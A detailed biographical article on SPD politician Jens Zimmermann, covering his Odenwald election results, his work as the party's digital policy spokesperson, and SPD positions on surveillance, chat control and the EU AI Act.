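# Jens Zimmermann: SPD member of the Bundestag and digital policy spokesperson, 2013 to 2025

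## Education, entry into politics and four elections in the Odenwald

Jens Zimmermann is a politician in the Social Democratic Party (SPD), Germany's main centre-left party. He sat in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament, from 22 October 2013 to 25 March 2025. He was his party's digital policy spokesperson there from 2018, and also worked on financial supervision and money laundering. He was born in 1981 in Groß-Umstadt, his home town, in the south of the state of Hesse. The town is in the Odenwald constituency, where he stood four times and won once.

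### The Bundestag and its two kinds of seat

The Bundestag passes federal laws and elects the chancellor, who heads the government. Members of the same party form a parliamentary group (*Fraktion*), which decides who speaks on which subject and who sits on which committee. Each committee covers one field, such as finance or digital policy, and its members come from the different groups. They go through a bill before the whole chamber votes on it. Members without a government post do most of their detailed work on legislation in these committees.

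Each voter has two votes. The first is for a candidate in the voter's electoral district, one of 299, and the candidate with the most votes wins the constituency seat, even with only a third of the vote. The second is for a party, and these second votes determine how many seats each party gets overall. A party's constituency seats count towards that total, and it fills the rest, called list seats, from its ranked lists of candidates in each of the sixteen federal states.

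Many candidates run in a district and on their party's list at once. A candidate who loses the district can still enter parliament if the party does well enough in the state and the candidate is high enough on its list. District and list members have the same rights and the same vote in parliament. For re-election, district members depend on local voters, while list members depend on the party's result and on the delegates who rank its candidates.

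No party won a majority of seats in these years, so coalitions governed. From December 2013 to December 2021, Angela Merkel of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main centre-right party, led two governments of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the SPD. Olaf Scholz of the SPD then became chancellor in a coalition with the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-market liberal party. Germans call it the traffic light coalition, after the three parties' colours. It broke up in November 2024, when Scholz dismissed his FDP finance minister. The SPD and the Greens then governed without a majority until after the early election of February 2025.

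The SPD belonged to every coalition that took office while Zimmermann was in the Bundestag, as the junior partner until 2021 and as the senior partner afterwards. This matters for interpreting his public positions because his parliamentary group, unlike an opposition group, needed its coalition partners' agreement to carry out its demands and shared responsibility for what the government did.

### Education and early work

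Zimmermann studied business before entering parliament. According to *Jens Zimmermann*, his speaker profile for the 2019 re:publica conference on digital society in Berlin, he took the Abitur, Germany's university entrance examination, in 2001. He then did a year of civilian service in ambulatory care. Germany still had conscription, and conscientious objectors did civilian service instead of military service.

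From 2002 to 2007 he studied business administration at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Bavaria and at Regent's College London, while also working for various companies and institutions. He stayed on at Eichstätt-Ingolstadt for a doctorate in the Department of Service Management, a branch of business studies that covers how firms run and sell services. He was a research assistant in the department until 2011 and then a freelance lecturer and consultant. His thesis on status and customer loyalty earned him a Dr. rer. pol., the usual German doctorate in economics and business, with the second-highest grade, magna cum laude.

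Zimmermann later worked on finance and digital policy in parliament, and his training was closer to finance. His degree and thesis had little to do with computing or technology law. He finished his doctorate in 2013, the year he entered the Bundestag, after about six years of work outside politics, most of them at a university.

### The SPD in Hesse

re:publica's profile records Zimmermann's membership of the SPD without a joining date, and it contains no local or district party office. It does include his membership of the Building, Agricultural and Environmental Workers' Union, a conventional tie for a Social Democrat, and of the Central Association of German Chimney Sweeps, a rather less conventional one.

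He was the SPD's Bundestag candidate by late April 2013 at the latest, almost five months before the election. Gemeinde Mainhausen's *Praktikum im Kindergarten Farbenland* (2013), a municipal press release of 29 April, introduces him as the candidate and describes a day he spent at a day-care centre in Zellhausen, a village in the constituency. He was spending a week on childcare and early education, which also included a day at a childcare facility in Brombachtal, in the Odenwald hills. On this evidence, his early campaign was about the everyday concerns of families in small towns, and digital policy had no visible part in it.

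His better-documented offices date from after his election. By 2019 he chaired the *Landesgruppe*, the group of SPD Bundestag members from Hesse, a post separate from the leadership of the SPD's state party. According to re:publica, he also led the SPD's working group of members under 40 and was deputy chair of the German-British Parliamentary Group, one of the Bundestag's bodies for contact with other parliaments. These positions suggest that he was well established in the SPD parliamentary group by his second term.

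### The Odenwald constituency

The constituency covers about 1,115 square kilometres of southern Hesse and had about 323,500 inhabitants in 2019. It includes all of the Odenwaldkreis, the eastern part of the Darmstadt-Dieburg district, where Groß-Umstadt lies, and several towns in the Offenbach district, among them Rodgau and Seligenstadt.

The SPD held the Odenwald district from 1949, when it was still called Dieburg, until 1983. The CDU then held it until 1998 and the SPD until 2005, when Patricia Lips won it back for the CDU by 79 votes out of more than 180,000. In 2009 she won by more than 18,000 votes. Lips was Zimmermann's main opponent in all four of his elections.

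| Election | Zimmermann (SPD) | Lips (CDU) | Gap in percentage points | SPD share of party votes in the district | Zimmermann's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57,586 (33.6%) | 80,323 (46.9%) | 13.3 behind | 28.1% | List seat |
| 2017 | 52,761 (29.0%) | 65,654 (36.1%) | 7.1 behind | 23.3% | List seat |
| 2021 | 57,172 (32.3%) | 49,367 (27.9%) | 4.4 ahead | 28.0% | Constituency seat |
| 2025 | 47,730 (24.8%) | 65,469 (34.0%) | 9.2 behind | 18.1% | None |

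### From the state list to the constituency seat, 2013 to 2021

In 2013 Zimmermann lost the district by a wide margin, although he did four points better than the SPD's candidate in 2009. He entered the Bundestag on the SPD's Hesse list. Das Parlament (2013), a weekly newspaper on the Bundestag's work, counted 229 members taking a seat for the first time, more than a third of the chamber, including 86 from the SPD. The Bundestag's register of members for that term also lists Pia and Sabine Zimmermann, both of the Left party.

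Both large parties did poorly in the 2017 election. Zimmermann's share fell by 4.6 points, but Lips's fell by 10.8, so he finished closer to her than before. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that had run no district candidate there in 2013, took 11.7%. Zimmermann again won his seat through the Hesse list.

Zimmermann won the district on 26 September 2021, when the SPD under Scholz came first nationally. He received 57,172 votes, 414 fewer than in 2013, when he had lost by more than 22,000. He won because he had regained most of the votes he lost in 2017 and because the vote for Lips, the CDU candidate, had fallen by almost 31,000 since 2013.

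Hesse as a whole moved the same way. SPD candidates won 14 of the state's 22 constituencies, according to the official results published by the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) in *Bundestag election 2021*. Zimmermann's 32.3% was the eighth-highest share among the 14 winners, so his result was fairly typical of the party's wins in the state.

There is still some sign that Zimmermann attracted a personal vote. In each of the four elections, his share of the first vote was between 4.3 and 6.7 points higher than the SPD's share of the second vote in the district. Part of this gap arises because supporters of small parties often give their first vote to a large party's candidate, who has a chance of winning. Lips ran ahead of the CDU for the same reason. But from 2017 onwards Zimmermann outperformed his party by more than Lips outperformed hers, and his margin was largest in 2025,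 the year he lost his seat.

### The defeat of 2025

In the election of 23 February 2025, the SPD's share of the national vote fell from 25.7% to 16.4%, its lowest in any federal election since the war. In the Odenwald, its party vote dropped from 28.0% to 18.1%, slightly behind the AfD's 18.8%. Zimmermann received about 9,400 fewer votes than in 2021, even though turnout in the district rose from 76.9% to 84.5%. Lips gained about 16,100 votes, and the AfD's candidate more than doubled that party's vote, to 35,565.

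Nearly 12,700 more people voted for Zimmermann than for the SPD's list. Some of them will have supported parties with no candidate in the district, such as the new Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which took 4.4% of the party vote. His result was respectable for an SPD candidate that year, but he was 17,739 votes short of winning the district.

His only remaining route into parliament was the state list, through which he had won his seat in 2013 and 2017. He stood eleventh on it, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Lists for individual Länder of parties*. Philipp Rottwilm, a mayor from the north of the state, stood ninth and entered the Bundestag. His biography on the Bundestag's website describes him as deputy chair of the group of Hessian SPD members, which Zimmermann had once led. The last seat filled from the list therefore probably went to the candidate in ninth or tenth place.

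That line had moved upwards because the SPD won fewer second votes, which left fewer seats for Hesse's Social Democrats, and because the Bundestag had shrunk. Under the old rules, a party could keep constituency seats beyond its proportional share, and the other parties then received additional seats to restore the balance. This had enlarged the chamber to 736 members in 2021. A 2023 reform fixed the number at 630. The SPD went from 206 seats to 120, a steeper fall than its loss of votes alone would have produced.

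Zimmermann's eleventh place also reflected the party's alternation of men and women from ninth to eighteenth place on the list. He was the next man after Rottwilm, and tenth place went to Melanie Wegling, a sitting member from Groß-Gerau. Nadine Ruf of Wiesbaden and Andreas Larem of Darmstadt, also incumbents, ranked lower, at twelfth and seventeenth. Eleventh place might have been enough in a better year for the SPD. Zimmermann's membership of the Bundestag ended on 25 March 2025, when the newly elected chamber first met.

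## The work of the SPD's digital policy spokesperson

The SPD parliamentary group elected Zimmermann speaker of its digital working group on 30 January 2018 (Dittmar 2018, *Berlin aktuell*), while the party was negotiating a new coalition with the CDU and CSU. He succeeded Lars Klingbeil, who had become the SPD's general secretary in December 2017. Zimmermann held the post until he left the Bundestag in March 2025. Johannes Schätzl, a Bavarian member who had sat with him on the Digital Committee, took over.

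Press releases from the first months give his title as *netzpolitischer Sprecher* (spokesperson on internet policy), and by November 2018 it was *digitalpolitischer Sprecher* (spokesperson on digital policy). The job was the same, but the newer title fitted it better because he also dealt with mobile masts, public administration and data law.

### How the office works

A working group is made up of the members of a parliamentary group who handle one policy field, with roughly one working group for each Bundestag committee. Its members discuss what they want from the government and sometimes agree on a position paper. For each bill or subject, one member acts as rapporteur, who studies the ministry's draft, hears experts and lobbyists, and negotiates changes with the coalition partners' rapporteurs. Points they cannot settle go to the spokespersons, and then to the deputy leaders of the parliamentary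 groups. The full parliamentary group decides how to vote, and members of a governing coalition seldom vote differently.

The spokesperson chairs the working group and speaks for the parliamentary group in the chamber, in committee and to the press. For example, Zimmermann was the first SPD speaker when the Bundestag reviewed four years of digital policy on 25 June 2021.

Committee work is a less visible part of the spokesperson's job. On 10 May 2023 the Digital Committee discussed a planned EU regulation on political advertising. Each group had three minutes per round for questions and answers together. According to the Bundestag's verbatim minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 37. Sitzung* (2023), Zimmermann asked whether the rules would also cover civil society organisations that comment on politics, and which personal data advertisers could still use. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister from the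 FDP, replied that the European Parliament and the member states disagreed on the first question. On the second, she could only refer to the continuing talks. Zimmermann had raised a real problem, and the committee's Green chair, Tabea Rößner, took it up after him, but it was the government that negotiated the regulation in Brussels.

A spokesperson cannot instruct a ministry or decide which ministry drafts a law, and the working group cannot choose which bills it handles. If a bill goes to the Interior Committee, the SPD's interior specialists negotiate it, and the digital specialists have to persuade their own colleagues before they can influence the coalition partner.

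### The Digital Committee before and after 2021

The Bundestag set up the Committee on the Digital Agenda in 2014. For most bills it was one of several advising committees (*mitberatend*), which send their opinions to the lead committee (*federführend*). The lead committee can ignore these opinions. It works through the text, settles the amendments and recommends how the chamber should vote.

In Zimmermann's first term as spokesperson, the committee had five full members from the SPD and seven from the CDU and CSU, according to the Bundestag's *Resilienz von Demokratien im digitalen Zeitalter im Kontext der Europawahl*, the minutes of a hearing on the European election. re:publica describes him as the head of the committee's SPD members. After the 2021 election, the committee became the Committee on Digital Affairs. By May 2023, it had 34 full members from the parliamentary groups, including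 ten from the SPD, and one member without a group.

The committee still did not control most digital legislation after its name changed. Its agenda of 10 May 2023 included six items for which other committees had the lead. The Interior Committee led on four, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The Labour Committee led on a European Year of Skills, and the Sports Committee on an AfD motion about a German bid for the Chess Olympiad. The Digital Committee led on two items at a meeting that December, but both were reports.

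Zimmermann's working group, rather than the SPD's interior or economic specialists, was the party's main negotiator on an important 2024 law implementing the EU's Digital Services Act.

### The coalition talks of 2017/18 and 2021

Zimmermann took part in both sets of coalition talks that the SPD held while he was active in digital policy. In 2017/18 he was an ordinary member of the digital policy negotiating group, where Klingbeil led for the SPD, according to WordDisk's *Jens Zimmermann (politician)*, a copy of his Wikipedia article.

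The resulting agreement promised a nationwide gigabit fibre network by 2025, backed by ten to twelve billion euros of public money, and a legal right to fast internet access. It also included better digital education, from day-care centres to vocational training. In the press release *Nie war ein Koalitionsvertrag digitaler* ("Never has a coalition agreement been more digital"), Zimmermann (2018) pressed for quick implementation. He said that no single ministry could deliver the plans and that the government needed effective coordination.

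The infrastructure promises were only partly kept. A 2021 law created a right to internet access, but the minimum speed set in 2022 was only ten megabits per second. In December 2023 the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, told the Digital Committee that a quarter of households had fibre connections. Including cable and other technologies, 74% could get gigabit speeds. The nationwide fibre network that the coalition had promised for 2025 was out of reach.

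The SPD had also wanted an interoperability duty requiring Facebook to let its users communicate with people on other networks. The CDU rejected it in the talks, according to Zimmermann's press release of 24 April 2018, *Datenskandal bei Facebook*. After it emerged that the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the CDU's internet policy spokesperson signalled that he was open to reducing dependence on Facebook. Zimmermann welcomed this change and asked the coalition for proposals before the summer break. He also called for oversight of algorithms and more staff and money for the federal data protection commissioner. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 later imposed interoperability on the largest messaging services, though not on social networks.

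Zimmermann was in a stronger position in 2021, when he led the SPD's four-member team on digital innovation and infrastructure in the talks with the Greens and the FDP. SPD (2021), the party's list of negotiators, puts him first, ahead of Mohrs, the Hamburg official Jan Pörksen and Elvan Korkmaz-Emre.

The three parties presented their agreement on 24 November 2021. According to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2021), it was more than 170 pages long. The text was unusually specific on digital civil rights. It ruled out general monitoring duties and the scanning of private communications, opposed mandatory upload filters and promised a right to encryption. It also provided for "vulnerability management", a procedure for getting security holes closed when public authorities learn of them. The Greens and the FDP had long campaigned on these subjects, so the SPD cannot take sole credit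 for the wording. Zimmermann nonetheless cited these passages repeatedly in the following years.

### Coordination, mobile masts and data, 2018 to 2019

His first big demand as spokesperson was for the government to have a single digital plan. The Merkel government had created a digital cabinet, a committee of ministers that first met on 27 June 2018. Before that meeting, the working group published the position paper *Eine digitale Agenda, die den Menschen dient* (Zimmermann, Esken and Mohrs, 2018). The paper welcomed the committee and called for a comprehensive strategy centred on participation for everyone and people's control over their digital lives. Saskia Esken was then his deputy in the working group, and Mohrs was the rapporteur.

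They also wanted the Digital Committee to have the lead on digital projects and to monitor the strategy, which would have taken work away from several older committees. The 2023 agendas show that this did not happen, even after the SPD had become the largest party in government.

In August 2018 the cabinet appointed a Digital Council of outside experts, as the coalition agreement had provided. Zimmermann (2018), in *SPD begrüßt die Einsetzung des Digitalrates*, welcomed the council but wrote that ministries were putting their own interests first and needed to wake from a digital "Sleeping Beauty" slumber. He warned that the council must not obscure who was responsible for coordination: Chancellor Merkel, her chief of staff Helge Braun and Dorothee Bär, the minister of state for digitalisation. All three belonged to the CDU or CSU. The criticism had substance, but it also let the SPD criticise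 its own government while blaming its coalition partner.

He also complained that the council had no members from civil society and asked it to consult such groups. The government had already chosen its experts, so he could hope only for consultation.

The digital cabinet approved an implementation strategy, *Digitalisierung gestalten*, in November, together with a strategy on artificial intelligence. In *Wichtige digitalpolitische Weichenstellungen* (2018), Zimmermann and Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD group, praised the focus on secure networks and digital skills. They wanted faster work on the right to internet access and more open government data. Their main objection was that the government talked about sharing data without proposing a legal framework for it. The SPD had proposed a "data for all" law to open up data held by a few large internet companies while respecting data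 protection.

At a cabinet retreat on 18 November 2019, the government adopted a mobile network strategy, with an additional 1.1 billion euros, and the outline of a data strategy. In *Mobilfunk- und Datenstrategie*, Zimmermann (2019) said more than 5,000 places had no mobile reception. He explained that the network operators had promised to provide 99% of the expansion and that the state would take responsibility for the last percent. He supported the public funding because he saw it as a precondition for digital life everywhere in the country, and he asked the government to involve the Bundestag in the data strategy before it was finished.

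Zimmermann had expected the full data strategy soon, but the cabinet did not adopt it until January 2021. The state company that was to fill the gaps in mobile coverage took even longer to produce results. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the Green member Maik Außendorf told the Digital Committee that the company had handed over one of its first funding approvals at the start of 2023 and that its first masts had just opened. This was four years after the mobile strategy. At the same meeting, Wissing reported that 4G covered 97% of Germany's area and said the company would close at the end of 2025.

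### The Digital Strategy of 2022

On 31 August 2022, the traffic light coalition adopted its own Digital Strategy at Meseberg, the government's guest house near Berlin. The strategy set targets for every ministry up to 2025. The government sent it to the Bundestag as a notification, which requires no vote, so the coalition's digital specialists had to influence it while ministries were still drafting it.

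In *Mit der Digitalstrategie steht der Fahrplan*, Zimmermann (2022) wrote that the government had taken up the SPD's comments on the first draft of its digital strategy. For example, it added vulnerability management after the SPD pointed out its absence. This was a modest win, because the coalition agreement had already promised it, but without the SPD's intervention the strategy would have omitted it. He also singled out a planned "data embassy" abroad, a new data institute and a secure digital identity, which he considered the basis for online public services.

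His remaining demand was for money. He argued that quick implementation would depend on the promised digital budget and on funds in each ministry's own budget. The Bundestag decides the federal budget, but the budget specialists negotiate it, not a digital spokesperson.

In the Digital Committee on 13 December 2023, Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CSU made a criticism similar to Zimmermann's in 2018. He argued that digitalisation was slow in Germany partly because the government had spread responsibility for it so widely. He noted that the committee had just discussed the EU's AI Act with the economics and justice ministries, and that the digital ministry had played no part. Wissing answered that the ministries coordinated closely and quickly agreed on common positions, and that the strategy gave them a clear course. Außendorf welcomed the division of responsibility, saying that every government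 representative there that day had achieved more than the previous minister of state for digitalisation.

Außendorf's answer was a jibe at Bär and did not address Brandl's point. Zimmermann had argued in 2018 that all ministries had to become digital under effective coordination, so he had no reason to object to shared responsibility as such. But he had also complained that year that coordination did not work, and renaming the transport ministry in 2021 had left much of digital law with other departments. In 2025, after he had left parliament, the next government created a separate digital ministry.

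### The Digital Services Act and its advisory board

The Digital Services Act is an EU regulation that requires online platforms, among other things, to deal with reports of illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to society. The regulation applied directly in all member states from 17 February 2024, but Germany still needed a national law, the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*, to name the responsible authority and set penalties.

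The Bundestag passed the law on 21 March 2024, about a month after the deadline. In December 2023, Brandl had reminded Wissing of his October statement that only a few technical details remained, and asked which budget would pay for any penalty if Germany missed the deadline. Wissing replied that senior officials had settled almost every political point and that he expected no EU infringement case. He also said the platform rules would apply in February in any event, which was true, but enforcing them in Germany also required a competent authority.

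The law made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications, the national coordinator, and gave it an advisory board of people from research, civil society and business. Rößner, who was also the Greens' rapporteur, said parliament had strengthened the board by giving it its own rights to information.

In July 2024 the coalition groups nominated ten candidates for the advisory board of the Coordination Office for Digital Services, five of them from civil society. The SPD nominated five, the Greens three and the FDP two, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste* (2024). The SPD's nominees included Lina Ehrig from the federation of consumer organisations and two people from digital industry associations.

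In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Mitglieder des Beirates bei der Koordinierungsstelle für digitale Dienste nach dem Digitalen-Dienste-Gesetz* (2024), the coalition groups declared that they had selected candidates for the digital services coordinator's advisory board for their expertise alone, not on party lines. Zimmermann said that the coordinator would have a decisive role in enforcement and that the board's expertise would be an important support. The candidates were qualified, but party ties remained. The SPD nominated Svea Windwehr of D64, a digital policy association with roots in SPD circles, and the FDP nominated Teresa Widlok of LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy. For Zimmermann, the board still addressed an old complaint, because civil society had been absent from the Digital Council in 2018 and now had seats by law.

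### Data retention, spyware and private messages

Zimmermann cast his clearest vote on surveillance before he became spokesperson. On 16 October 2015 the Bundestag passed a bill from the CDU/CSU and SPD groups that required telecommunications companies to store data on who had contacted whom, and when, for ten weeks. The official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2015), records 404 votes in favour and 148 against. Among SPD members, 129 voted for the bill, seven abstained and 43 voted against it, including Zimmermann, Klingbeil and Esken. Zimmermann had no spokesperson's post to protect at the time, and his vote could not change the result.

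The limits of Zimmermann's remit mattered more once he became spokesperson. In June 2021 the Merkel coalition allowed Germany's intelligence services to use what critics call the *Staatstrojaner* (state trojan), software installed on a suspect's phone or computer that reads messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The Interior Committee led on the legislation, and its minutes list Uli Grötsch as the SPD's rapporteur.

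The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 233. Sitzung* (2021), the record of the debate on 10 June, shows Stephan Thomae of the FDP sharply attacking the SPD. He read out a statement from the previous day by Esken, by then the party's co-leader, who called the decision wrong and a security risk for the economy. Thomae added that such software depends on security holes that criminals can also use. Grötsch defended the law as a response to right-wing terrorism and to extremists who communicate through encrypted messengers. He said the SPD had refused the CDU and CSU's wish for full searches of computers and had secured more parliamentary oversight. The law passed despite the opposition of Esken, who had a background in digital policy.

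From August 2021, a temporary EU regulation allowed messaging services to search voluntarily for material showing child sexual abuse. Around the change of government later that year, Zimmermann said that the SPD opposed backdoors, meaning deliberate ways around encryption. In his view, they went far beyond what the party had in mind for vulnerability management. The news site Euractiv reported his comments, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised the report.

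The larger dispute began on 11 May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order providers to search private messages for child sexual abuse material. German critics call the plan *Chatkontrolle* (chat control). Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so a provider could comply only by weakening the encryption or checking messages on the user's device.

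Zimmermann and the SPD's spokespersons on interior and legal policy responded the same day in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Sexuellen Missbrauch ohne Beschränkung der Kommunikationsfreiheit wirksam bekämpfen* (2022). All three supported the aim of fighting child abuse and wanted to protect confidential communication. Zimmermann called on the government to keep to the coalition agreement, which ruled out message scanning and included a right to encryption. He expected ministers to negotiate on that basis and to support every effective measure that left confidentiality intact. His position was consistent with his vote in 2015. This time he also had the support of his group's interior specialists, which the opponents of the spyware law had lacked.

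The Bundestag had no vote on the regulation itself, because EU governments and the European Parliament decide such laws. The Interior Ministry, under Nancy Faeser of the SPD, led the negotiations for Germany. The Digital Committee held a public hearing on the proposal on 1 March 2023. In June 2024 the FDP justice minister, Marco Buschmann, announced that Germany would not agree to chat control. This was in line with the coalition agreement, but the coalition broke up that November without passing the right to encryption it had promised.

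## Positions on artificial intelligence and the EU AI Act

Zimmermann set out his position on artificial intelligence most clearly in a one-page statement of 1 April 2022, issued with his SPD colleague Parsa Marvi while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Afterwards, Marvi and Armand Zorn, the working group's rapporteurs for the Act, spoke about it more than Zimmermann did.

### How the Act works and who negotiated it

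The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. It allows high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, if providers meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and some other systems, it mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. Most remaining uses carry few or no new duties. As with chat control, the Bundestag had no vote on the Act, so Zimmermann's only formal influence was through the German government's position in the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

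Under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Bundestag can give the government an opinion on an EU proposal. The government must take the opinion into account but need not follow it. The Left party proposed such an opinion on the AI Act in 2023, but the Digital Committee rejected the motion. Governing parties usually prefer to talk to their ministers, but the economics ministry, under the Greens, and the justice ministry, under the FDP, led Germany's work on the Act, so the SPD had to go through its coalition partners.

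### The statement of April 2022

A year after the European Commission proposed the Act, neither the Council nor the European Parliament had settled its position. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2022), Zimmermann and Marvi asked the government to press for rules that allowed innovation and protected fundamental rights. They thought Europe could lead in AI if it regulated sensibly. Their model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which they described as a gold standard for many countries. The quotation is attributed to both men, so it is unclear who contributed which point.

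They welcomed the Commission's principle that riskier uses of AI should face stricter rules, arguing that AI must not harm consumers' economic interests or people's right to decide what happens to their personal data. They wanted the principle to apply to the state as well as to companies.

Their red lines were social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition. They gave little argument for this beyond the high risk of both uses, but their position had political backing, because the 2021 coalition agreement had already called for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public and automated scoring by the state. They added that the Act's scope needed particular care, presumably because a narrow definition of AI would leave risky systems outside the rules.

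They also asked for a public register of AI systems, so that people affected would know where such systems were in use, especially in public administration. Someone who does not know that software helped assess their benefit claim has no reason to question how it did so.

They thought the Act would fail without trust, and they based their last two demands on this. They wanted people to have a right to an explanation and to correction, and they wanted Germany to set up a national authority early to supervise AI systems, as some other countries were doing.

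### The group's later statements

The SPD group published at least five more press releases on the Act between September 2022 and February 2024. All five quote Marvi and Zorn, not Zimmermann. He led the working group that issued them, so he shared responsibility for their position, but the wording is not his.

The first appeared on 26 September 2022. The Czech Republic, then chairing the Council's negotiations, had proposed a compromise that would have made it easier for systems to avoid the high-risk category. The German government objected, and Marvi supported the objection in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), calling the proposal a back door for providers of risky AI. He also wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and independent checks on high-risk systems.

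In January 2023 the group followed with a twelve-point position. Marvi later referred to a resolution of the whole parliamentary group from that month, so this is the closest thing to a collective SPD position on the Act. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), released on 18 January, added emotion recognition to the previous year's two red lines. Marvi wanted to keep the broad definition of AI, while Zorn called for a larger high-risk category and said the Council's position still urgently needed improvement.

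The European Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's release of that day, *KI-Verordnung* (2023), was more favourable. Marvi praised the Parliament for adding binding rules on generative AI, which produces text or images. Zorn still saw a large gap, because the original proposals let companies certify many of their own high-risk systems. He also called for a national transparency register for public administration, repeating the demand of April 2022.

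The group departed from that statement once. On 8 November 2023 the Left asked the government, in its motion, to name and fund a national authority. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Marvi replied that this would be premature, because nobody could design a suitable authority before the content of the Act was clear. The argument was reasonable but hard to reconcile with the group's call nineteen months earlier for an authority to be set up early. A month after Marvi's reply, once negotiators had reached a deal, Marvi and Zorn wrote that discussion of the supervisory structure had to begin at once.

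Their last release, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), came out on 2 February, the day the member states voted on the deal. They expressed relief that the government had agreed to support the deal and argued that the Act was worth passing despite its compromises. They wanted Germany to use the room the Act left to member states to set stricter rules on biometric identification and improve protection at work.

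The Digital Committee held a hearing on this room for manoeuvre on 15 May 2024. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) lists Zimmermann as a full member of the committee, but he did not speak. Marvi asked which supervisory tasks should be central and how the authority could draw on knowledge from research and civil society. Zorn asked about employees' say over AI at work and about the European Commission's new AI Office. Rapporteurs normally handle such hearings, so we can infer little from Zimmermann's silence about his interest in the subject.

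### The dispute over general-purpose models

General-purpose models, also called foundation models, are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for them, and by autumn 2023 they had become one of the hardest points in the negotiations. The Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that develop them. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*, which summarises reporting by Euractiv.

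The German, French and Italian governments reasoned that the danger lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, as Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* explains. They called their proposal "mandatory self-regulation". Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, supported it, arguing that developers cannot assess all of a model's risks because they cannot foresee everything customers will do with it, and that the technology changes so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date. German data protection authorities instead called for regulation of the models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 30 November.

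The Digital Committee discussed the dispute on 15 November. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Joana Cotar, a member without a parliamentary group, asked about an accusation by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that Germany and France were obstructing the talks to protect national companies such as the German developer Aleph Alpha. Anna Christmann of the economics ministry did not answer the charge directly, but said that the government wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for developers in Europe. Earlier in the meeting she had said that the government wanted transparency rules for the development of models, with the main part of the Act covering their use.

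The SPD took a middle position. It had voted a week earlier against the Left's motion to class all foundation models as high-risk. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), a release of 10 December, Marvi and Zorn were pleased that the final deal avoided this blanket classification. They also welcomed the stricter rules for powerful models with "systemic risk" and the end of plans for self-regulation, which their own government had backed the month before.

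The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The group's releases and the SPD's contributions to these committee debates do not include Zimmermann's own view of the dispute, of catastrophic risk or of the possible loss of human control over AI. His statement of April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, mentions neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control. The closest SPD contribution came from Marvi, also on 15 November, when the committee discussed the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted two weeks earlier. He asked about criticism from civil society groups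 that the summit's declaration concentrated on distant risks at the expense of present ones. Christmann agreed that governments also had to watch the effects of current models closely. Because Marvi was asking about other people's criticism, his question is not clear evidence of his own opinion, and it is not evidence of Zimmermann's.

### The demands compared with the adopted Act

The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The table compares it with what Zimmermann and Marvi had asked for.

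| Demand of April 2022 | Articles | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | 5, 6, 50 | Bans, requirements for high-risk systems, and disclosure duties for some others | Met |
| No social scoring | 5(1)(c) | A ban for public and private bodies where a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate disadvantage, or to disadvantage in an unrelated context | Met |
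| No biometric identification in public spaces | 5(1)(h), 26(10) | A ban on real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions; police may still search recordings afterwards under conditions | Partly met |
| Public register of AI systems | 49, 71 | An EU database that covers mainly high-risk systems, with a non-public section for police and migration authorities | Partly met |
| Right to explanation | 86 | A right for people whom a decision based on most types of listed high-risk system significantly affects | Partly met |
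| Right to correction | 85 | Only a right to complain to the supervisory authority | Not met |
| Early national authority | 70, 113 | A duty to name authorities by 2 August 2025, which Germany missed by almost a year | Partly met |

This looks like a fairly good result, but it is weak evidence of influence. The Commission's draft already contained the risk-based approach, a ban on social scoring by public authorities, a database and national supervision. The European Parliament added the right to explanation, which was not in the draft.

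On facial recognition, a national parliamentary group could achieve little even when its government agreed with it. Christmann told the committee in November 2023 that Germany clearly supported a ban on real-time recognition. Other member states wanted exceptions and got them, including for finding kidnapping victims and preventing terrorist attacks. Marvi and Zorn called the lack of a full ban regrettable, though they thought the limits would at least prevent mass surveillance.

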